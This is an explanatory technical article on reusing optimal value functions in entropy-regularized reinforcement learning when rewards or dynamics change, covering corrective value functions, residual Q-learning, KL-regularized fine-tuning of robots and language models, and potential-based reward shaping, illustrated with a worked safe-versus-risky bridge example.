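# Transferring optimal value functions across changes in reward and dynamics, and from a safe training environment to a risky one

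## What does it mean to transfer a value function?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Many of its methods produce a value function, which gives the future reward the agent can expect after each action in each situation. The function can be stored as a table or approximated by a neural network. Transferring a value function means reusing it when the problem changes, instead of learning a new one from scratch. The problem may change because the designer wants something different from the agent, or because the world responds differently to the same actions, as when a robot moves from a simulator to a factory.

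The main reason to transfer a value function is that learning from scratch can take a lot of experience. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, cites OpenAI's controller for a robot hand, which needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, surveyed transfer when the subject was still fairly new and described its core idea as using experience from one task to help with another. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, later gave an exact version of this idea. They proved that the value function of the new problem equals the old one plus a correction, which the agent can learn. They also suggested, in passing, that an agent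 could experiment in a safe environment and carry the solutions to a dangerous one.

### Decision problems and their values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes its current state, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The dynamics, written p(s′|s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy, π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action in each state.

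Suppose, for example, that an agent must get from A to a goal G. It can take a bridge straight to G or a detour through B. The goal gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. A ditch D gives −10 and also ends the episode. All other rewards are 0. The fifth state is an end state, which the agent never leaves. In the safe environment, the bridge always holds. In the risky one, it drops the agent into the ditch with probability 0.2.

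| State | Action | Reward | Next state, safe (p) | Next state, risky (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | bridge | 0 | G | G with probability 0.8, D with probability 0.2 |
| A | detour | 0 | B | B |
| B | go on | 0 | G | G |
| G | leave | +10 | end | end |
| D | leave | −10 | end | end |

The agent receives the +10 or −10 when it leaves G or D, one step after it arrives. The reward therefore depends only on the current state and action, and the two environments differ in only one row of the table.

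The last part of an MDP is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 (here 0.9) that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 1, the bridge and the detour would both be worth 10, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter route. With γ = 0, both would be worth nothing, because both rewards are delayed. Murphy makes the same point with a corridor of five cells, where a discount factor of 0.9 leads the agent to take the shortest path.

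The value V(s) of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. Both depend on how the agent behaves afterwards, and the optimal value functions assume that it behaves as well as possible. They satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state:

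Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′, and E averages over next states s′ drawn from p. For a guessed Q, the Bellman residual at a state and action is the right side of the equation minus the left side.

Value iteration solves the equation by putting the current guess into the right side, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. In the safe environment, we start with zeros everywhere. After the first sweep, the table has 10 at G and −10 at D. After the second, B and the bridge are both 0.9 × 10 = 9. The detour is still 0, but the right side of its equation is now 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so its residual is 8.1. The third sweep removes that residual, and nothing changes afterwards. The solution is Q(A, bridge) = 9 and Q(A, detour) = 8.1.

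Real problems take longer to solve. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers available when they wrote their chapter. In practice, agents approximate the solution instead, and a good approximation is worth keeping.

An agent that has the table of action values can choose an action without knowing where it leads. At A, it compares two numbers and takes the action with the larger one. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the optimal action-value function as, in effect, a cache of one-step look-aheads. The drawback for transfer is that the table doesn't record the dynamics behind its values. The 9 beside the bridge is correct only if the bridge always holds, and an agent that has only the table cannot tell that the 9 depends on this.

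### Charging the agent for leaving a prior policy

An agent that cares about reward alone takes the bridge every time, since 9 is more than 8.1, and it would do so if the margin were a thousandth. The theory of Adamczyk and colleagues belongs to a variant called entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which the agent pays for departing from a reference policy. This is the prior policy, π0. It might be a habit of exploring at random, or the behavior that collected earlier data. The agent chooses π to maximize

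J(π) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) ( rₜ − (1/β) log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π0(aₜ|sₜ) ) ) ]

where the sum runs over time steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The logarithm is positive for an action that the agent takes more often than the prior policy would, and negative for one that it takes less often. Its average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The inverse temperature β sets the price: each unit of divergence costs 1/β units of reward. The prior policy must give every action some probability, since otherwise the cost could be infinite.

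*Soft Q(λ)* (2026) credits this penalty to work by Emanuel Todorov in 2006 and 2009, among others, and notes that with a uniform prior policy it reduces to the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning of Brian Ziebart (2010). *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) lists several other ways to arrive at the same objective, including one that treats control as a problem of statistical inference. Adamczyk and colleagues value the framework partly because its optimal policies keep exploring and tolerate some disturbance to the rewards and dynamics. The framework also suits their algebra, which uses exponentials of values throughout. Adding two value functions multiplies their exponentials, so an old solution can be separated from its correction.

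The solution at a single state takes only a few lines. Write Q* and V* for the soft value functions, meaning the best achievable discounted reward less the cost of departing from π0. The agent must pick probabilities π(a|s) that maximize the average of

Q*(s, a) − (1/β) log( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ).

Murphy solves the case without an explicit prior policy by means of a Lagrange multiplier, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, and the same steps work for any π0. Set the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero. The result is that the expression above must be the same for every action. At the optimum, then, no action is better than another once the agent has paid for choosing it as often as it does. Solving for the probabilities gives the optimal policy,

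π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ π0(a′|s) exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

which is the prior policy reweighted by exp(βQ*). The common value of all the actions is the soft value of the state:

V*(s) = (1/β) log Σ π0(a|s) exp(βQ*(s, a)).

This "soft maximum" takes the place of the ordinary maximum in the Bellman equation, and the result is the soft Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)].

If the reward also depends on the next state, the reward goes inside the average. The penalty for choosing an action at s is included in V*(s) but not in Q*(s, a), because there the agent has already chosen a.

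We now solve the safe bridge with β = 1 and a uniform prior policy, which gives each route from A a probability of one half. The agent has a choice only at A, so the action values there stay at 9 and 8.1. The soft value of A is log(½e⁹ + ½e^8.1) = 8.65, and the agent takes the bridge with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e^8.1), or 71%.

Both actions are worth 8.65 here, as the equal-worth condition requires. The agent takes the bridge more often than the prior policy would, so a penalty of 0.35 lowers the bridge's value from 9 to 8.65. It takes the detour 28.9% of the time, less often than the prior policy would, so a bonus of 0.55 raises the detour's value from 8.1 to 8.65. Other policies do worse. An agent that always took the bridge would receive a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, and end up with 8.31. One that followed the prior policy would receive no penalty and average 8.55.

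The penalty for departure determines how consistently the agent chooses the bridge. At β = 0.1, it takes the bridge on only 52% of trips. At β = 10, it takes the bridge on all but about one trip in 8,000, and V*(A) rises to 8.93. As β approaches infinity, the soft maximum becomes the ordinary maximum and the problem returns to plain reward maximization.

Anyone who reuses a stored value function has to know whether it was computed with a bonus for randomness or a penalty for leaving a uniform prior policy. Many programs use the bonus, as does soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that Murphy describes. With the bonus, the agent still takes the bridge 71% of the time, but the value of A is 9.34 instead of 8.65, because the formula with the bonus sums over the actions, while the one above averages over them.

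Value iteration also works for the soft equation, because every sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this reason for the version without an explicit prior policy, and Adamczyk and colleagues rely on the same property for theirs. The sweeps therefore converge to a unique solution from any bounded starting table. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps cut the error to less than a tenth of its initial size. Because the starting table can be chosen freely, an agent can start from the solution to an earlier problem, which is the simplest form of value transfer.

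### What may differ between the two tasks

Adamczyk and colleagues define a task as an MDP together with an inverse temperature and a prior policy. The agent already has Q* for the solved task and can compute V* and π* from it using the formulas above, but it has not yet found these functions for the new task.

The new task may have a different reward. In the paper's example, an agent that has learned to reach one goal in a maze must now reach another. Or the new task may have different dynamics, as when the floor of the maze becomes slippery. The paper treats these cases separately and notes that the results can be combined when both change. In the bridge example, only the dynamics change, from p in the safe environment to q in the risky one.

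The states, the actions and the discount factor γ stay fixed, so the theory does not cover a robot that gains a joint or a camera. The main theorems also keep β and the prior policy π0 fixed. Similar results are expected for a change in γ or β but are not stated. Adjusting the reward compensates for a change in π0.

Keeping the set of states fixed requires more from the designer than it may seem, because the safe environment's states must include the ditch, D, even though no action in that environment leads to it. An agent that learned by exploring the safe environment from A would never visit D or find out that it is worth −10. The example has a value for D only because it comes with a full description of the problem.

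### Why carry values and not only a policy

A simpler plan would be to keep the policy and discard the values. *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Jinnai and colleagues, 2018) examines both options for an agent that faces a series of tasks drawn from a common distribution. It first identifies the starting policy that performs best on average across the tasks, then considers methods that give the agent a starting value function.

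In the entropy-regularized setting one can say exactly what a policy leaves out. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

(1/β) log( π*(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

From the policy at A, the agent can recover that the bridge is better than the detour by 0.9, but not the actual value of either. The same split of 71% to 29% would fit values of 9 and 8.1, 0.9 and 0, or −100 and −100.9. The actual values matter as soon as an action starts to lead somewhere new. To judge a bridge that sometimes fails, the agent must know the values of G and D, which it cannot recover from the policy because neither state offers a choice.

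Optimal values also tend to change gradually from task to task. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of distance between MDPs and proved that optimal values are Lipschitz continuous with respect to it, meaning that the gap between two optimal value functions is at most proportional to the distance between the tasks. Optimal policies in ordinary reinforcement learning have no such guarantee, because a tiny change in reward can change which action is best when two are nearly tied.

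However, a value function close to the correct one is still wrong. Lecarpentier and colleagues use this closeness to speed up learning on the next task. Adamczyk and colleagues have the agent learn the difference as a corrective value function K*, which it adds to the old Q*.

### The 2022 paper

Jacob Adamczyk, Argenis Arriojas and Rahul Kulkarni, of the physics department at the University of Massachusetts Boston, wrote the paper with Stas Tiomkin, of the computer engineering department at San José State University. They released a preprint in December 2022 and published the paper in June 2023 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence.

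Adamczyk and colleagues had two aims, neither of them about safety. The first was a theory of reward shaping, which means adding rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had worked out in 1999 which rewards can be added this way in ordinary reinforcement learning, but Adamczyk and colleagues knew of no matching result for the entropy-regularized kind. The second aim was a more general account of composition, in which an agent combines the solutions of several tasks to solve a new one. Exact results on composition existed only under tight restrictions on how the tasks could differ. Both aims required working out how the optimal value functions of two tasks are related.

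In line with those aims, their experiments use small mazes, with the dynamics and rewards supplied in full, and measure how many sweeps of value iteration the computer needs with and without earlier solutions. The dynamics do not change in any of the experiments.

The proposal about safe environments takes up one sentence, directly after a theorem about what an old solution is good for under new dynamics. The proposal is that learning in an environment that is "safer" to experiment in can yield solutions to tasks in another environment, where testing may be more difficult, expensive or dangerous. It refers only to "tasks" in the plural, and the task someone actually wants solved may not be among them.

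## What must be added when the reward changes?

Suppose the designer of the safe bridge adds a toll. The bridge still holds and the detour still leads to the goal, so most of what the agent has learned remains correct. It needs a function K that it can add to its old action values to get the new ones. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that K is the optimal value function of a third task, so the agent can learn K with the methods it used for the first task. The proof is shortest in a general form, which works for any starting guess and for changes in both the reward and the dynamics.

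### Correcting a guess

Write r̃ for the reward of the new task, and Q̃* and Ṽ* for its soft value functions. Let Q0 be any bounded guess at Q̃*, such as an old solution or an engineer's estimate. The guess implies a value for each state and a policy ρ, by the same formulas that apply to optimal values:

V0(s) = (1/β) log Σ π0(a|s) exp(βQ0(s, a))

ρ(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(βQ0(s, a)) / exp(βV0(s))

Now write the correct answer as the guess plus a correction, Q̃* = Q0 + K. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so

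π0(a|s) exp(βQ̃*(s, a)) = exp(βV0(s)) ρ(a|s) exp(βK(s, a)).

Summing over the actions, taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the value of the state in the new task:

Ṽ*(s) = V0(s) + V_K(s), where V_K(s) = (1/β) log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(βK(s, a)).

V_K is the soft maximum of K, with ρ in the place of π0. The last step is to put both sums into the new task's soft Bellman equation and move Q0 to the right-hand side:

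K(s, a) = { r̃(s, a) + γ E[V0(s′)] − Q0(s, a) } + γ E[V_K(s′)].

The braces contain the Bellman residual of the guess, which is called the corrective reward, κ. The whole line is again a soft Bellman equation, for a task with reward κ, the new task's dynamics, and prior policy ρ. A soft Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so K must be that task's optimal value function, K*.

The corrective reward is zero where the guess is already consistent, but K* can still be nonzero there because it adds up the discounted future residuals. Adamczyk and colleagues state this result for guesses built from several solved tasks, but their proof works for any guess.

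The corrective task also has the same optimal policy as the new task, even though its rewards are a table of residuals that need not resemble the rewards the designer cares about. This is because the agent in the corrective task is penalized for departing from ρ, which already incorporates the guess. Its optimal policy is proportional to ρ exp(βK*), and therefore to π0 exp(βQ0) exp(βK*), which equals π0 exp(βQ̃*). Normalizing this last expression gives the optimal policy of the new task.

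### The old solution as the guess

Now take the old solution as the guess, Q0 = Q*, and change only the reward. The guess's policy is then the old optimal policy π*. The old Bellman equation says that r + γE[V*] equals Q*, so nearly everything in the residual cancels, leaving κ = r̃ − r. The correction therefore satisfies

K*(s, a) = r̃(s, a) − r(s, a) + γ E[ (1/β) log Σ π*(a′|s′) exp(βK*(s′, a′)) ].

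This is the first theorem of the 2022 paper. It is exact for a reward change of any size, in any number of states.

If the bridge has a toll of 2 and β = 1 as before, the corrective reward is −2 for taking the bridge from A and 0 everywhere else. The toll changes nothing after the agent has crossed, so K* is also −2 for the bridge and 0 for every other action.

| At state A | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
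| Old value Q* | 9 | 8.1 |
| Correction K* | −2 | 0 |
| New value Q̃* | 7 | 8.1 |
| Old policy | 71% | 29% |
| New policy | 25% | 75% |

The last row can be calculated in two ways, with the same result. Using the new values and the uniform prior policy, the bridge's share is e⁷ / (e⁷ + e^8.1), or 25%. Using the correction and the old policy, it is 0.711e⁻² / (0.711e⁻² + 0.289), also 25%.

A toll of 2 lowers the value of A by only 0.95, from 8.65 to 7.69. An agent that kept its old policy would pay the toll on 71% of trips and lose 1.42. The agent loses less than this because it moves most of its trips to the detour, and the soft maximum in V_K accounts for that change automatically.

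K* at one step can reflect a reward change at a later step. If the toll of 2 applied to the step from B to the goal, K* would be −2 at B and 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 for choosing the detour at A, even though the reward for that choice has not changed.

### Reusing old records

The agent may not have to make any new trips to learn the correction. The dynamics are the same in both tasks, so records of what followed each action are still valid except for the rewards, which someone who knows the new reward function can replace. In the toll example, a record of the agent taking the bridge from A, receiving 0 and arriving at G becomes a record of it receiving −2. Adamczyk and colleagues show that such relabelled data are enough to learn the new values, and they credit the idea to Hunt and colleagues (2019).

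The soft Bellman equation has an average over next actions inside a logarithm, and the single next action in each record is a poor substitute for that average. An agent with few actions can compute the average from its own table, but an agent with continuous actions needs a further approximation.

A more serious problem is coverage. An agent with β = 10 takes the detour on the safe bridge about once in 8,000 trips, so a log of 1,000 trips would probably contain no detours. Once there is a toll, the detour is the better route. The missing data would do no harm in this case, because a correction that starts at zero happens to be right for the detour. But if the second toll, on the step from B, also came into force, the agent could not learn from the log that the detour leads to that toll.

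### What the correction saves

In tabular value iteration, learning K* is the same computation as learning Q̃* from a warm start. If K starts at zero and Q̃ starts at Q*, then after every sweep the table for Q̃ equals Q* plus the table for K. Adamczyk and colleagues prove their theorem by showing this by induction. K* is therefore easier to learn than Q̃* only in the sense that the old solution provides a good starting point.

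With the toll on the bridge, both versions finish in one sweep. One changes K from 0 to −2, and the other changes Q̃ from 9 to 7. Starting from a table of zeros takes three sweeps, as it did without the toll.

How many sweeps a warm start saves depends on its initial error, which is the largest entry of K*. A start from zero has an initial error equal to the largest entry of Q̃*. If the warm start's error is a tenth of that, the number of sweeps needed to guarantee convergence falls by 22 at γ = 0.9 and by 114 at γ = 0.98. A warm start can also hurt. If the designer changed the reward at the goal from +10 to −10, the old table would be off by 20 at G, while a table of zeros would be off by 10.

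The experiments in the 2022 paper do not separate the effect of learning a correction from the effect of a warm start. Adamczyk and colleagues combined two solved tasks in a spiral maze and plotted how quickly value iteration converged, averaged over 25 random initializations. The correction, K*, converged much faster than the new value function learned directly, and they conclude that learning K* is the better choice. However, the direct learner did not start from the old solutions. If it had started from the same guess, its curve would have matched the one for K.

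The two methods do differ when the agent learns from sampled experience, even in a table. Suppose the agent has solved the task on the risky bridge, and the toll is then added to that bridge. Each crossing gives a noisy estimate of the bridge's new value, which is −2 + 9 = 7 if the bridge holds and −2 − 9 = −11 if it does not. These estimates average 3.4, but an agent that updates Q̃ needs many crossings to learn this. An agent that updates K with the reward difference gets −2 every time, because the old value already accounts for the chance that the bridge fails.

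This method reduces noise, but the agent keeps any error in the old solution. If the old table for the safe bridge held 9.5 instead of 9, adding −2 would give 7.5 instead of 7, and further training on the reward difference would never remove the error. A warm start would remove it in one sweep. A correction that used the full Bellman residual as its reward would too, but it would bring back the noise.

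Training a neural network on one state changes its output in others, so an agent that continues to train its old network can lose values that were correct. Freezing the old network and training a second one for K protects those values. The second network can also start with outputs near zero, so the agent falls back on its old values in unfamiliar states. However, the agent must store and run both networks, and each further change of task adds another. K may also be harder to fit than Q̃, although it is simple for a toll at one place.

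There is some evidence from robotics that a frozen copy helps. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve policies that imitate human demonstrations. They note that policies trained with earlier methods of this kind often unlearn good actions. Their method first recovers a value function from the imitating policy. The policy's log-probabilities show how the actions in a state compare, and a few trial runs supply the state's overall level of value, which the log-probabilities leave out. The method then keeps two copies of the value function. One stays frozen and scores the imitating policy's action, the other keeps learning and scores the new policy's action, and the robot takes the action with the higher score.

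In simulation, this raised success rates from 50–60% for the original policies to 80–100% in most environments. On a real robot, the method learned tasks such as pipe assembly in one to two hours. It uses the frozen copy to arbitrate rather than as a term in a sum, so the result supports the idea of protecting old values more than it supports K itself.

### When departing from the prior policy is free

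Adamczyk and colleagues leave ordinary reinforcement learning, the limit in which β grows to infinity, to future work. The limit of their equation is easy to take, but also easy to get wrong. The old policy π* equals π0 exp(β(Q* − V*)). Substituting this into the update for K and letting β grow turns the soft maximum into an ordinary one:

K(s, a) = κ(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of { K(s′, a′) + Q*(s′, a′) − V*(s′) } ].

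The difference Q* − V* is the old advantage of an action, which is zero for the best old action and negative for the others. With the toll on the bridge, the old advantages at A are 0 for the bridge and −0.9 for the detour. Adding the corrections gives −2 and −0.9. The larger is −0.9, so the new value of A is 9 − 0.9 = 8.1, which correctly matches the value of the detour, now the best route.

The agent must keep the advantages of all the actions, not only the old greedy action. If it remembered only the greedy action, it would wrongly set the loss at 2, which is the loss from continuing to use the bridge. If it took the largest K, it would wrongly set the loss at 0, because the detour has no toll. That ignores the fact that the detour was worse to begin with.

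At finite β, the agent can recover these advantages from the policy, but only if it stores the probabilities precisely. If it rounded the detour's tiny probability at β = 10 to zero, it could not recover the detour's advantage of −0.9. This is a practical reason to store log-probabilities instead.

### Changing the reward without knowing the old one

The equation for K* uses only the reward difference and the old policy from the old task. An agent can therefore compute the new policy without knowing the old reward or the old values, but only because the dynamics are fixed. In the toll example, the old probabilities of 71% and 29% and the toll were enough to compute the new probability of 25%, without the old values of 9 and 8.1.

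Li, Tang and colleagues built a method on this in *Residual Q-Learning* (NeurIPS 2023). They wanted to adapt policies trained to imitate people, such as driving policies. Nobody wrote down a reward for such a policy, but a user may still want to add a requirement, such as a preferred lane, without losing the humanlike style. The method assumes that the old policy is optimal, in the entropy-regularized sense, for some unknown reward r, and looks for the best policy for ωr plus the added reward, where the weight ω sets how much the old behavior should count.

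Their derivation replaces the unknown reward by old values, using the Bellman equation, and then replaces the old values by log-probabilities plus a term that depends only on the state. The state terms cancel. In the notation used here, with κ for the added reward and β̃ for the inverse temperature of the new policy, the result is

K(s, a) = κ(s, a) + γ E[ (1/β̃) log Σ exp( β̃ ( K(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′) ) ) ], where ω′ = ω/β.

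If ω is 1 and the two temperatures are equal, this equation reduces to the one from Adamczyk and colleagues. The more general version is useful because nobody knows the β of a policy that imitates people. β enters only through ω′, so Li and colleagues treat ω′ as a single setting to tune. They built three algorithms on the equation: one for discrete actions, one for continuous actions, and a tree search that needs a model of the dynamics but no further training. In tests in four simulated environments, including highway driving and parking, the policies could pursue added goals while still performing the original tasks.

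Equivalently, the agent can add ω′ log π to the new reward and solve the sum as an ordinary entropy-regularized task. The log-probability replaces the old reward and differs from it by a kind of reward shaping that does not change the best policy. With β = 1, log π is −0.34 for the bridge and −1.24 for the detour. Subtracting the toll lowers the bridge's value to −2.34, and the exponentials of −2.34 and −1.24 are again in the ratio of 25 to 75.

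*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this second form to change a policy while it is running. The planner starts with the actions the old policy would take, generates many random variations, and simulates each one with a learned model of the dynamics. It scores each variation by the added reward plus ω′ log π and moves the plan toward those that score well.

The researchers tested the method on GT Sophy 1.0, a racing agent that has beaten the best human players of the video game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy tends to cut across the grass at the edge of the track, which works in the game but would be dangerous in a real car. They had the agent's policy network but not its value function, and wanted it to stay on the track without losing much speed.

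| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Off-course steps |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.77 | 93.13 |
| With the planner | 123.34 | 9.03 |
| With the planner, after updating the dynamics model | 122.93 | 4.43 |
| Retrained by residual Q-learning, over 80,000 laps | 130.00 | 0.87 |

The planner reduced off-course steps by about 95% and increased lap time by about 4%. It needed roughly 2,000 laps of data to learn the dynamics and 100 more to update them. Residual Q-learning could not finish a lap after 2,000 laps of training, but after 80,000 it produced the most cautious driver.

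The log-probability term was essential in the racing game. A planner that drew its variations from GT Sophy's policy but scored them only for staying on the track failed to complete a lap. Wang and colleagues point out that a car can stay on the track by standing still. In three of four environments with simpler simulated robots, the planner scored about the same without the term, probably because drawing variations from the old policy already kept the robot close to its old behavior. The exception was a four-legged robot that had learned to run in one direction and received an added reward for moving sideways. Its total reward was 6,847 with the term, 6,104 without it, and 6,334 under the old policy.

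These methods require someone to write down the added reward. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead infers it from a person who watches the robot and takes over when they dislike its behavior. It estimates only the difference between the person's reward and the robot's, then applies residual Q-learning to that difference. In simulated and real-world tests, this took fewer interventions than estimating the person's whole reward, an approach that discards what the old policy already gets right.

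### The penalty as an old reward

Many engineers already solve the corrective task when they use KL-regularized fine-tuning. The agent starts from a trained policy and maximizes a new reward, but is penalized for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained policy. The penalty is usually explained as a way to keep the agent from drifting too far. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger explanation, which is the theorem on reward changes read from right to left: if the trained policy was optimal for some reward at the same temperature, fine-tuning finds the best policy for the old and new rewards together.

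Real policies rarely meet these conditions. They are not quite optimal, and common implementations use the same amount of randomness in every state, which an optimal soft policy would not. Wang and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two separately weighted parts, one on the old policy's log-probability and one on the new policy's randomness. They compared the options on three simulated robots, each with an added reward. The numbers are total rewards, old plus new, for the best checkpoints from five training runs.

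| Robot | Old policy, unchanged | New reward only | KL penalty | Two separate weights | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,357 | −1,314 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,715 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,341 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

On HalfCheetah, the robot lost its ability to run when fine-tuned on the new reward alone, but kept it when either form of the old policy's log-probability was added to the reward. On Hopper, every kind of fine-tuning did worse than leaving the old policy unchanged. The theorem rules this out when the old policy is optimal and training is exact, so at least one of its conditions must have been far from met.

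Much of the gap between the KL penalty and the separate weights comes from their settings. For Ant, the KL version gave the old log-probability a weight of 0.0001, to match the temperature of the original training, and the other version gave it 0.01. A weight of 0.0001 is close to zero, and the KL version behaved much like training on the new reward only, so the result is not evidence that the KL form is bad in itself. The experiment shows that the weight derived from the theory can be far from the one that works.

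### Fine-tuning language models

Language models are the most widely used systems with this structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward and penalizes it for diverging from the original model.

The simplest description of fine-tuning treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. Nothing follows the response, so the correction is just the reward, K* = κ, and the best fine-tuned model gives each response with probability proportional to π(a|s) exp(βκ(s, a)), where π is the original model. If the original model gives one of two answers 71% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 2 lower than the other, the same arithmetic as for the toll shows that the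 best fine-tuned model at β = 1 gives it 25% of the time.

Wang and colleagues apply their reading of the penalty here too. If human language reflects some implicit reward, and the original model has learned to write as people do, then RLHF maximizes that implicit reward plus the learned one. This helps explain why a fine-tuned model keeps its general abilities. But the existence of an implicit reward follows from the mathematics, and the reward need not match anything people value. For single responses, any model that gives every response some probability is optimal for a reward equal to its own log-probability divided by β.

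The same formula can be used to recover the reward from the original and fine-tuned models. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original's, divided by β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model so that this implied reward agrees with people's choices, and therefore needs no separate reward model.

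Developers also have old reward models that are wrong but related to what they want, such as one trained for another language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* whether such models could reduce the number of human comparisons. Their answer depends on coverage, which is how often one policy gives the responses that another often gives. The coverage coefficient is the average of π_best(a|s) / π(a|s) over responses drawn from the best policy. It equals 1 when the two policies agree, and it is large when π almost never gives a response that the best policy often gives. In the toll example, the old policy's coverage coefficient for the new policy is 2.0 at β = 1 and about 8,100 at β = 10.

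Huang and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, a policy whose value is close to the best must also cover the best policy well:

coverage ≤ 1 + Cβ × (value of the best policy − value of π).

The value here includes the penalty, and C grows roughly as exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible reward. Without a penalty, there is no such guarantee, because a policy that always picks the second-best response may lose almost no value and yet never try the best one. With a penalty, a developer who has several old policies can collect data with the most valuable one without worrying that it will miss the responses that matter. However, C can be too large for the bound to be useful. If R is five times the penalty per unit of divergence, C is about 22,000, and the bound is weak until the policy is already very close to the best.

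Their algorithm mixes ordinary online learning with data from whichever candidate policy looks most valuable. One of the candidates is a policy that the algorithm distills from its own data so far. The algorithm's total loss compared with the best policy eventually grows as the square root of the number of steps, at a rate that does not depend on the size or complexity of the set of possible policies.

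Huang and colleagues tested a simplified version on news summarization with T5-small, a language model with 80 million parameters. A larger reward model stood in for the human judges. The imperfect sources were two automatic measures of similarity to a reference summary and two larger T5 models, whose log-probabilities served as rewards.

After three rounds, the model's summaries beat those of a model trained without transfer 54.0% of the time, give or take 1.2 points. They nearly tied with those of a model that relied on the best source throughout, winning 50.6% of the time, even though the first model didn't know in advance which source was best. The gain over no transfer is real but small, and the judges were simulated, which makes them more consistent than people. By the third round, the model had outperformed its sources, and the algorithm had gone back to learning from the model's own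 responses.

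## Which reward changes leave the best policy the same?

Residual Q-learning works because the old policy's log-probability, used as a reward, has the same best policy as the unknown reward. Reward shaping also depends on knowing which rewards share a best policy. This knowledge matters when inferring a reward from an agent's behavior, because an observer cannot tell such rewards apart.

### Rewards that cancel out

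A bonus for progress is meant to help a slow learner, but it can change which policy is best. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reproduce the problem with a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, the agent gains 2 on each step forward and loses only 1 on each step back, so going back and forth forever eventually earns more than reaching the goal.

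*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) avoids this by deriving the bonus from a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole trip, the potential the agent gains on arriving at each state cancels the potential it loses on leaving, because the two are discounted equally. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent's actions can't change.

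If the designer of the safe bridge adds a plain bonus of 4.5 for reaching B, the detour's value rises from 8.1 to 12.6, which is more than the bridge's. If the bonus comes instead from a potential of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, the agent still receives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on arrival, but it loses 5 when it leaves B. Discounted back to A, that loss is 4.5, which cancels the bonus and leaves the detour's value at 8.1.

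The general proof takes one line. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γE[ max { Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) } ].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is Q* − Φ. The values of all actions at s shift by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The values of any other policy also shift by −Φ(s), so a policy falls short of the best by the same amount in the shaped task as in the original. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus (1975).

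### Shaping with a prior policy

The one-line proof also works for the soft Bellman equation, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action and can be moved outside the soft maximum. Adamczyk and colleagues gave a longer proof that shows how shaping relates to the corrective task.

They first showed how to change the prior policy without changing the solution. At each step, the agent receives r − (1/β) log(π/π0). If the designer replaces π0 with π1 and adds (1/β) log(π0/π1) to the reward, this quantity stays the same for every policy, so the best policy and V* do too.

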